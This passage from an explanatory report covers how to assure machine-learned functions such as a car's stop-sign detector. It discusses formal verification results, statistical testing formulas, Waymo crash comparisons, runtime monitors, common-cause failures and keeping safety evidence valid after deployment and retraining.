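The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe best shows what the tools can do. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an exception in 1,182. People design these problems with the tools in mind, so a 94% success rate does not mean it could verify 94% of industrial networks.

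Four hundred of the problems involve image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The winner left 209 problems unsolved in total, so it solved at least 191 of these 400. Another 18 problems involve VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters. Failing all 18 would barely change the winner's total, so the total is no evidence that anyone can verify a network of that size. Some of the VGG16 problems also change only a single pixel.

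The problems closest to the stop-sign detector are much smaller than the real task. One set uses sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and tests each on only three photographs. Another uses a version of YOLO, the type of detector in Hawkins's example, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. Its images have 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, compared with over six million in a high-definition frame. The tool has to show that at least one box still identifies the object, which is relevant to missed signs but would not rule out false detections.

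Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, and the table includes four of them. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of very small photographs. The permitted change is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Permitted change to each value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proven correct for all permitted changes | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
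|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These scores are too low for a stop-sign detector in a car. The wide network's results also show why a timeout is hard to interpret. The network gets more unaltered images right than the standard one, but the tool proved robustness for fewer images and timed out on one image in seven. Some of those images may be robust and others not.

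Developers can handle larger networks by accepting a weaker guarantee. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV, a tool that offers such a method alongside its ordinary proofs. The method scales better, but it only shows that the property holds with a certain probability, so the developer has to justify the statistics as well as the property.

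The tools can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid exception. One tool did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug, and the winner did so once. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had no recorded errors. An assessor who relies on a proof needs a reason to trust the tool, such as the same result from a second tool built independently, or a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs.

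A proof also applies only to the network that the tool analysed. The car in the example runs a version with less precise parameters, and small differences in arithmetic can change an answer that is close to the boundary. The developer therefore has to verify the version in the car or show that the difference cannot matter.

Formal verification is much more useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters per network. Engineers can state what it should advise over a range of flight situations and check the entire range. Proofs could therefore be a major part of the safety case for a function like this, while for a camera-based detector they can at best support the test results.

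### Counting neurons

Because ordinary code coverage reveals little about a network, researchers have proposed measures of its internal activity. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen level. A neuron that no test image has activated may contribute to behaviour that nobody has seen, so low coverage is a reason to look for more images.

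High neuron coverage is weak evidence that a network has been tested thoroughly. In aircraft software, engineers can trace tested code to a requirement, but they cannot trace a neuron to one, and the same neuron may respond to a sign, a tail light and a red coat. A few varied images could activate most of the network even if none of them shows a sign in fog. Testers can also raise coverage by lowering the activation level at which a neuron counts as covered.

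*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests based mainly on accuracy, variety of inputs or neural coverage provide limited evidence that the whole system is safe. The paper is a research agenda, so this is an expert judgement, not an experimental result. It does fit the stop-sign example, where the hazard is a car entering a junction without stopping, and counting active neurons doesn't show how likely that is. Counting the combinations in DR5 is more useful because each one describes a situation the car could meet.

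### Can the model explain itself?

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If the map for a stop sign highlights the white line on the road, the detector may have learned the shortcut described earlier, and the developer can check by painting out the line in the image. An explanation used this way suggests a test, and the test result goes into the safety case.

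A heat map that highlights the sign shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not which feature of the sign it responded to, such as the octagonal shape, the red colour or the letters. A detector that relies on colour may miss a faded sign, even if all its heat maps look right. The method that draws the map can also be inaccurate, so the developer should check that covering the highlighted area changes the detector's output and that covering other areas does not. Maps of correct detections also do not show why the detector misses other signs.

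Sometimes a supplier's contract prevents a car maker from examining the model and its training data. Four of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed could treat the model only as a black box, and one said this was because the supplier would not share the details. A car maker in this position can still cover parts of an image and see how the output changes, but it cannot inspect the neurons, run most formal verification tools or check the training data against DR1 to DR5. To do those things, it would have to secure access to the model and the data before signing the contract.

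## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

The car in the running example is allowed to miss at most 1 stop sign in 200. Suppose testers drive it past 50 signs and the detector finds them all. A detector that misses 1 sign in 20, ten times the limit, would also pass that test about 8% of the time. Fifty signs are therefore too few, and before they start, the testers can calculate how many they need.

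### The zero-failure formula

A trial is one approach to a stop sign, and the detector fails if it does not report the sign in time for the car to stop. Let p be the failure probability that the developer wants to rule out. If a detector fails with probability p and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse detector has a smaller chance. The developer chooses a, the largest acceptable chance of passing such a detector, and needs:

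(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(a). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence level is 1 − a, so 95% confidence means a = 0.05. For p = 0.05, the formula gives 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. The last column of the table shows how many trials the developer needs if the test allows one failure.

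| Failure probability to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (1 in 20) | 59 | 93 |
| 0.005 (1 in 200) | 598 | 947 |
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.000001 (1 in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

When p is small, the test needs about 3/p failure-free trials, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many.

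The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate at the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the detector in the car is good enough, which also depends on what the developer knew about that detector before the test.

A network that always produces the same answer for the same image can still have a failure probability because, as Pai explains, the images it receives vary by chance. If Pr(x) is the probability of input x in use, the failure probability is the sum of Pr(x) over all the inputs that the network gets wrong. The same detector can therefore have different failure probabilities in Phoenix and London.

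### What one failure does to the count

If the test allows one failure, a bad detector can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one. The developer then needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a

For a limit of 1 miss in 200 signs, allowing one miss during the test raises the number of signs needed from 598 to 947. The developer has to choose between the two tests in advance. If the testers plan for 598 signs, see one miss, and then decide to continue to 947, the detector gets a second chance to pass. A detector that misses 1 in 200 signs would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

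If the engineers change the detector because of the miss, they have a new detector and must start counting again.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses only 1 sign in 1,000, five times better than the limit, would get through 598 signs without a miss only 55% of the time, but it would pass the 947-sign test 76% of the time. A developer who expects a few misses can save effort by planning a longer test that allows for them.

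### Why signs are the trials

Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so 3,000 frames are not 3,000 independent trials. At about 173 frames per approach, they show only about 17 signs. Detecting all 17 would only rule out a miss rate above about 16%, whereas a developer who counted every frame as a trial might claim a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Approaches can also be too similar to count as separate trials. If testers drive past the same 20 signs 30 times each, they have 600 approaches, but a sign hidden behind a tree contributes 30 failures and a clear one contributes 30 successes. The testers need to approach different signs, chosen from across the operating domain, at different times of day.

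The probability that the runway-sign detector described earlier fails to confirm a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. By the zero-failure formula, testing that limit directly would take 14,978 independent approaches without a failure. That is a large number, but an airline fleet could complete it.

### The limits of testing

Some required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software whose failure could kill everyone on board. The usual target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years.

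Running several independently written programs and taking a vote does not avoid this testing, according to Butler and Finelli. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't assume independence, because different programmers make some of the same mistakes, and that testing for it takes as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to two detectors trained on similar images.

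Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit from another direction. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a disciplined development process, and concluded that it could support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims thousands of times stronger.

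The guidelines for aircraft software deal with this by deliberately avoiding failure probabilities and requiring more rigorous development where a failure would be worse, as Pai notes. This approach is weaker for learned functions, which have a much shorter history.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do not exceed that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the automated cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below the limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

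These results limit what a developer can show about a whole car or aircraft by testing alone. A single learned function often has an easier target, because other parts of the system can catch its errors. The runway-sign detector needs about 15,000 approaches rather than billions of hours because pilots are also looking for the signs. An assessor then has to check that the pilots and the detector do not miss the same signs, for example in low sun.

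### Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

The zero-failure formula leaves out what the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge through a prior, which describes how probable each possible failure rate is. But a complete prior is hard to justify, and one chosen for convenience can produce an optimistic answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to accept only part of a prior, and the calculation fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Suppose the earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the detector's failure probability is no higher than a small value ε. The developer wants to show that it is below a limit p, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, if the detector is good, its failure probability is exactly ε, and if it is not, its failure probability is only just above p, where testing has most trouble exposing it.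 After n trials without a failure, the probability that the detector meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 1 in 10,000, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the detector is as good as ε needs to see 830 trials without a failure to become 95% sure that it meets the limit. An assessor who is 80% sure needs 1,731, and one who is 50% sure needs 3,270, which is more than the 2,995 from the ordinary formula. The comparison is only rough because the two methods give different kinds of result, but it shows that weak earlier evidence does not reduce the number of trials needed.

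In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They found that prior knowledge helps substantially only if the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before the vehicle goes on the road.

For a learned function, the value of θ is the hardest part of the calculation to justify. Proofs might justify a high value for a small network with five inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks described earlier. For a stop-sign detector, the developer would have to argue from the quality of the data, the development log and results from similar detectors, and there is no agreed way to turn that evidence into a value such as 90%. If the developer also used the same test results to choose θ, the calculation counts them twice.

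### A reliability model for learned components

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) propose another way to use more than a count of successes, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their model is for classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and needs two estimates for each cell, the probability wᵢ that an input in use falls into it and the probability λᵢ that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The overall failure probability is:

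P(failure) = Σ wᵢλᵢ

Three very large cells are enough to show how this works. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Share of signs in use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.48% |

Low sun causes most of the failures although it affects only one sign in a hundred, so the developer knows where to look for improvements. In the actual model, each cell contains inputs that differ only slightly. The developer estimates the wᵢ from data collected in use and the λᵢ from robustness tests, which change an input slightly and check whether the answer changes. The model also gives the uncertainty of the total, so the developer can state an upper limit.

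Dong and colleagues tried the model on artificial data, standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. These trials show that engineers can carry out the calculation. They are weaker evidence that the result is correct, because checking a very low failure probability would require running the system for the long period that the model is meant to make unnecessary.

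The model assumes that every input in a cell has the same correct answer, which is reasonable only if the cells are small. But a high-definition frame contains over six million numbers, and splitting the range of each in two would give more than 2 to the power of six million cells, so Dong and colleagues have to compress the images and sample the cells. Both steps add uncertainty. The estimates of wᵢ must also be accurate where data are scarcest. If low sun affected 2% of signs instead of 1%, the total in the table would rise from 0.48% to about 0.78%.

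### Are the test inputs like those in use?

All of these methods assume that the trials reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose the developer tests the detector on 2,995 signs without a miss, but none were filmed in low sun. If low sun affects 1% of signs in use and the detector misses all of those, its true miss rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish. More trials without low sun would lower the calculated limit but would not correct this error.

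If the sample matches the operating domain, about 30 of the 2,995 signs will have low sun behind them. The overall result is then sound, but detecting all 30 only rules out a miss rate above about 10% in low sun. The developer needs to show a much lower rate, because every car in the fleet would share the weakness.

For the same reason, the zero-failure formula does not give the miss rate on the road if testers deliberately made the verification data harder than normal driving. To estimate that rate, they can run a separate random test or weight the limit for each condition, as in the earlier fog example. If they use weights, the result also has to include the uncertainty in those weights.

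Testers also have to know the true mixture of inputs. Pai says that developers cannot know this distribution exactly, and that a constant failure probability makes sense only over a period in which the distribution is expected to be stable. A new housing estate, a wet autumn or a change in how the council trims trees can alter it. Human crash rates also depend heavily on place. In Waymo's comparison data, described below, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

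### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest published record. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, up to June 2026. It compares the cars with all human drivers on similar streets in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. It includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

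The best outside check covers fewer miles. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. They took the mileage from Waymo but made their own judgments about the crashes.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
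|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Serious enough to report to the police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 82% | about 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% | about 85% to 99% |

The intervals for Waymo's figures were calculated independently, using its crash counts, and they treat the human crash rate as exact, although it is an estimate. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference.

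Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading the crash reports and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They acknowledge that this is subjective. They rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate if they had wrongly rejected 139 of those 308, or 45%.

Waymo's 182 injury crashes are enough to measure a difference as large as the 82% reduction reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The article describes Waymo's mileage as marginal beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but the uncertainty in the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had.

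Infobae also reports the criticism that the average human-driven car is old and lacks automatic emergency braking. An earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this by including a comparison with newer cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Neither group is limited to careful and competent drivers, the standard a developer might choose for an acceptance criterion. Waymo has modelled an unimpaired, attentive driver, but says it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

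There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. Some of the reduction is because there were fewer people to injure, since 31 of the 64 cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. But the rate of police-reportable crashes, which include property damage, was 68% lower too.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, we would expect about 1.1 Waymo cars to have been in a fatal crash over that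 distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

Small groups of crashes are just as inconclusive. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on only three Waymo crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's larger record, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists is 86% lower than the human rate.

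The results are also weak evidence about other places and companies. The IIHS president, Harkey, described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies in the United States have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for a fleet that keeps its mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes those fleets by comparing the mix of crash types. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison does not measure crash rates, so a fleet could have the same mix as human drivers and ten times their crash rate.

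A fleet record also cannot show that one learned function is reliable. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence about the whole car, but it does not show how often a particular detector missed a sign and something else prevented a crash. Waymo says the record is not meant to establish whether the system is safe enough, and that it decides this in a safety case before each release.

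### What a changed model does to the evidence

The formulas assume that every trial tests the same function. When developers retrain the detector, its failure probability changes by an unknown amount, so the old version's successes no longer count directly towards the new one. Retraining can introduce new errors even if the overall score stays the same, as the disagreements between copies of ResNet-50 showed.

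Testers can run both versions on the same recorded approaches and look for signs that the old version found and the new one missed. If they see none in 2,995 approaches, they can say with 95% confidence that the update causes new misses on fewer than 1 sign in 1,000. The comparison is useful for finding what went wrong, but it takes as many signs as testing the new version from scratch. A comparison of this size also cannot support a claim much stronger than 1 in 1,000, even if the old version had a record of a million signs.

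A fleet faces the same problem on a larger scale. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than 16 months, and the company could not change the software during that time. The published 271.3 million miles go back several years, so a failure rate calculated from them is an average over past software versions.

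The old record still has some value. If a company's last ten updates all made its cars safer or left them about the same, that is a reason to expect the same of the next one. Conservative Bayesian inference can include this evidence through θ. The argument is much stronger for a small correction than for a new network trained on different data.

Evidence from testing is weakest when the developer does not control changes to the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that a supplier may update a model without notice, so the product's owner cannot assume that the version it tested is the one in use. If a hospital tested a language model on 3,000 dictated letters and the supplier then updated it, the hospital would have no trials of the version its doctors were using.

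## How is the claim kept true in use and after retraining?

Even a developer who controls every update has to change the stop-sign detector once before anyone drives the car, to move the model from the training computers to the small computer on board. After that, the roads, the weather and the car change even if the model stays the same. The safety case makes a claim about the car in use, so the developer needs evidence that the claim still holds after each of these changes.

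### Moving the model into the car

Paterson and colleagues ask for a log of deployment assumptions, covering the hardware, sensors, software libraries and mix of inputs the model will receive. The table gives invented examples for the stop-sign detector.

| Assumption | How it could become false | How the developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has the position and angle it had in testing. | A garage replaces the windscreen and remounts the camera slightly tilted. | A calibration check each time the car starts |
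| The car runs the library version that the testers used. | A routine software update replaces it. | A version check before each release |
| About 1% of signs have low sun behind them. | The company starts selling the car further north. | A comparison of recorded driving with the verification data |
| The car uses the detector only in daylight. | A driver sets off at dusk. | A light sensor |

Engineers then compare the finished car with this log. In the example, the on-board computer matches the log, but converting the model from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite reduces the precision of its parameters, a step called quantisation.

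Suppose the parameters lie between −1 and 1, and the car stores each as one of 256 evenly spaced values. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can shift a parameter by up to 0.004. That hardly matters for a parameter of 0.9, but it is 40% of a parameter of 0.01. Many of the shifts cancel out, but a faint sign that scored just above the detection threshold may now score just below it.

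A small loss in detection rate can break a requirement. If the original model detects signs in 95.3% of frames and the converted one in 94.8%, the converted one fails SR1. The plan for repeating the verification on the car's hardware has to state the expected results and explain why the tests are sufficient, and the team repeats this process for every later update. The team should also run the original and converted models on the same images, because the missed signs behind a half-point loss could all be in fog.

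The on-board computer may also be slower. If it processes only 10 frames a second instead of 30, the decision software gets about 58 frames instead of 173 over the last 80 metres at 50 km/h, so a rule that needs a certain number of detections will confirm the sign later.

### What can a runtime monitor watch?

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks the detector while the car is driving and triggers a fallback when the conditions for safe use no longer hold. It has to rely on indirect evidence of trouble because nobody labels the images from a moving car, so it can't count missed signs directly.

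One kind of monitor checks the inputs. It might measure image contrast to recognise fog, or test whether the image is unlike the training data, as SMIRK does. Another kind uses the model's confidence values. This helps with doubtful detections but not with signs the detector misses completely, because a missed sign has no box and therefore no confidence value. Monitors can also look for implausible outputs, such as a sign that appears in only one frame, or a junction where the map shows a stop sign and the detector reports none.

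Developers find it hard to decide when such a monitor should raise an alarm. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and five had trouble defining suitable measures. One said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

Zheng and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, one way to connect a monitor to a fallback. A learned controller normally operates the system. When the monitor detects a violation, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. In a car, the simpler controller might slow down and pull over.

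The fallback needs time to work. A car braking gently from 80 km/h needs about 82 metres to stop, so an alarm 50 metres before the junction is too late for gentle braking. A fog monitor can raise the alarm long before the next sign. A monitor that compares the detector's output with the map can raise it only after the detector should have reported the sign, which leaves much less distance to brake.

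### Missed alarms and false alarms

Suppose a car passes 20,000 stop signs and the detector misses 100. The monitor catches 90 of those misses and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other signs. This cuts the miss rate from 100 to 10 in 20,000, but 199 of the 289 alarms are false. If the developer makes the monitor more sensitive, it might catch 95 misses and raise false alarms at 5% of the other signs. That would be five more catches and about 800 more false alarms.

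Each false alarm can make the car slow down for no reason in front of other traffic. Frequent false alarms also lead drivers to ignore the warning or switch the system off. A monitor that discards doubtful detections is even worse for stop signs, because some of those detections may be correct. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had seen the share of correct detections fall for this reason. The interviewee also said that a car has little spare computing power for monitoring.

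*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a learned function that checks people's work. The study followed the introduction of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. The tool examines digital images of prostate biopsies, flags suspected cancer and suggests a grade. In one phase, covering 386 patients at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded their diagnosis before they saw the tool's.

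The study's rules required review of 142 of these cases, and pathologists chose to review 16 more. The pathologists changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 cases, about one for every seven or eight reviews. Five of the changes could have affected treatment. The tool also flagged 23% to 41% of the cases with a final diagnosis of benign, depending on the hospital, though there were few benign cases in this phase. Of the 11 cases it missed, nine were suspicious growths that pathologists could not confirm as cancer, a category on which they often disagree.

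These figures probably overstate how well the tool works, because the pathologists had seen its output before they settled on the final diagnosis. If that output led them to accept a wrong answer, the study counted the answer as correct. Even so, the figures show how many false alarms can come with a reasonably useful check. False alarms are easier to tolerate in a hospital, where someone has to look at a slide again, than in a car, where they cause needless braking.

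### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often add a second channel, such as a map of stop signs, so that the car stops if either channel reports a sign. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 signs. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both fail. If p is the failure probability of each channel and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then:

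P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one failure in 10,000 signs. The pair fails about a hundred times as often as in the first calculation. If β stayed the same, making both channels twice as reliable would only halve the pair's failure rate. Even if only 1% of failures had a common cause, the pair would fail about once in 91,000 signs.

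For learned functions, the common cause can be the training data. Two detectors trained on the same images may both miss snow-covered signs because those images include none. A laser scanner is less sensitive to low sun than a camera, but a branch can hide the sign from both. A map fails for different reasons, such as a sign being put up only last week, so it may be better to pair with the detector. That advantage shrinks if the developer also used the map to find signs for the training set, since the detector may then have trouble with the same unusual signs that the map leaves out.

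A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the detector. If they use the same camera, dirt on the lens may blind both. Some of the practitioners in Heyn and colleagues' study worried that companies now rely on the monitor alone for safety. One said that the model and monitor should provide it together.

To estimate β, testers can count how many of the signs missed by the detector were also missed by the second channel. This takes a lot of driving, because a detector that fails once in 1,000 signs produces only 100 misses in 100,000 signs. Testing the pair directly is no easier when the limit is strict. By the zero-failure formula, testers need about 30,000 approaches without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that joint failures occur less than once in 10,000 signs.

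The pathologist and Paige Prostate also form two channels, and how the hospital uses them affects their independence. In the phase described above, the tool's output could not influence the pathologist's first diagnosis. In the last phase, pathologists could see the output while they read the slides. At one hospital, this was about 30 hours faster than working without the tool, but it makes it easier for a pathologist to repeat the tool's mistake.

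### New hazards in an unchanged product

Connecting a product to a hospital's other systems can create new hazards, even if its model stays the same. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) examined Paige Prostate at one hospital after regulators had approved it. The team, which included clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers, drew the path of a biopsy from the patient to the final report and asked at each step what would happen if information were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect.

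They found eight hazards. The table shows five of them, with the team's own ratings.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Change from the developer's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reports no cancer on a slide that contains it. | Low | Significant | Moderate | Extra control; risk unchanged |
| The tool detects cancer but points to healthy tissue. | Low | Negligible | Minor | Extra control; risk reduced |
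| The tool detects cancer but marks too little of it. | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| The tool's grade differs from the pathologist's. | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More precise definition |
| The result arrives late. | Low | Negligible | Minor | None |

Jia and colleagues describe the under-marked tissue more cautiously than Paterson and colleagues do, calling it a refined definition of a hazard rather than a new hazard. The developer may therefore already have considered a broader version of the hazard.

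Deployment most clearly affected the causes of hazards. The hospital did not want the tool to have access to patients' identities, so the hospital's software removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A matching error could attach a negative result to a patient with cancer, even if the model's output was correct for every slide. The team added a control that opens the results through a unique link for each patient. The developer could hardly have tested this arrangement in advance, since each of the three hospitals connected the tool differently.

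The team can also replace its rough ratings with measurements from use. Jia and colleagues rated the probability of a different grade as "medium". In Browning and colleagues' study, the tool's grade group differed from the pathologist's first one in 114 of 281 malignant cases, and by more than one group in 26 of those. Pathologists also disagree with one another about grades, so this is not an error rate. But the hospital can put the rate of disagreement in its safety case and use it to check whether the rating and the training it gives pathologists still seem adequate.

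Companies often fail to connect results from use to the safety argument. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers control machine-learning systems in use. Many proposed ways to detect changes in the data or keep records, but few linked the resulting signals to the people responsible and to the evidence an auditor would examine. More studies described a design or prototype than tested their proposals in realistic operation.

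### Revising confidence while the system runs

One way to make the link is to attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a value beyond the threshold counts against the claim. Some indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while others give an early warning. For the stop-sign detector, a developer could record how often the car first detects a sign from less than 40 metres away.

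Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such indicators to revise the confidence in a claim automatically. They tried the method in a simulator, on a model that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. Subjective logic describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

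b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and colleagues then increase the uncertainty because the test data may have faults.

While the car drives, the monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After ten frames, it calculates a second opinion with the same formulas. If two of the ten frames have violations, the belief that the indicator holds is 8/12, or 0.67, and the disbelief is 2/12, or 0.17.

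The method then combines the two opinions. Adding the new observations to the old ones would lower the belief in the claim only from 0.9558 to about 0.9551 (leaving out the added uncertainty), because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. Herd and colleagues want a violation to have an immediate effect, so they add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. If the fraction moved equals the disbelief in the indicator, the belief in the claim falls to about 0.80. It then rises again slowly with each window that has no violations.

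In the simulations, belief in the claim fell when the model missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, and then recovered slowly. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced few observations. This behaviour suits a warning system, but the belief value is hard to interpret because the method deliberately departs from ordinary probability. A belief of 0.80 does not mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true.

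An assessor could also challenge the indicator. A model that misses four cones out of ten in every frame never triggers a violation, so the belief in it would rise even though its recall is only 60%. Frames with no cones also count as successes, so an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. Herd and colleagues assume that successive windows are independent, but at 30 frames a second two neighbouring windows may show the same cones.

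The biggest obstacle to using this monitor on a real road is that it needs the cones' actual locations, which the simulator supplies. A car could partly make up for this by counting, once it detects a nearby cone, the earlier frames in which it missed that cone. It would still not count cones it never detected. Until someone measures how well such substitutes work, a fall in belief is a good reason to investigate, but a rise is weak evidence that the detector is safe.

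### Which evidence survives retraining?

If an investigation shows that the model needs retraining, the developer has to work out which parts of the safety case still apply. The hazard analysis may be unaffected, but the test results belong to the old model. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes attaching each result to one version of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the model file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Even if the developer only converted the detector to TensorFlow Lite, the earlier results would therefore no longer be attached to it, and the developer would have to show which of them still hold.

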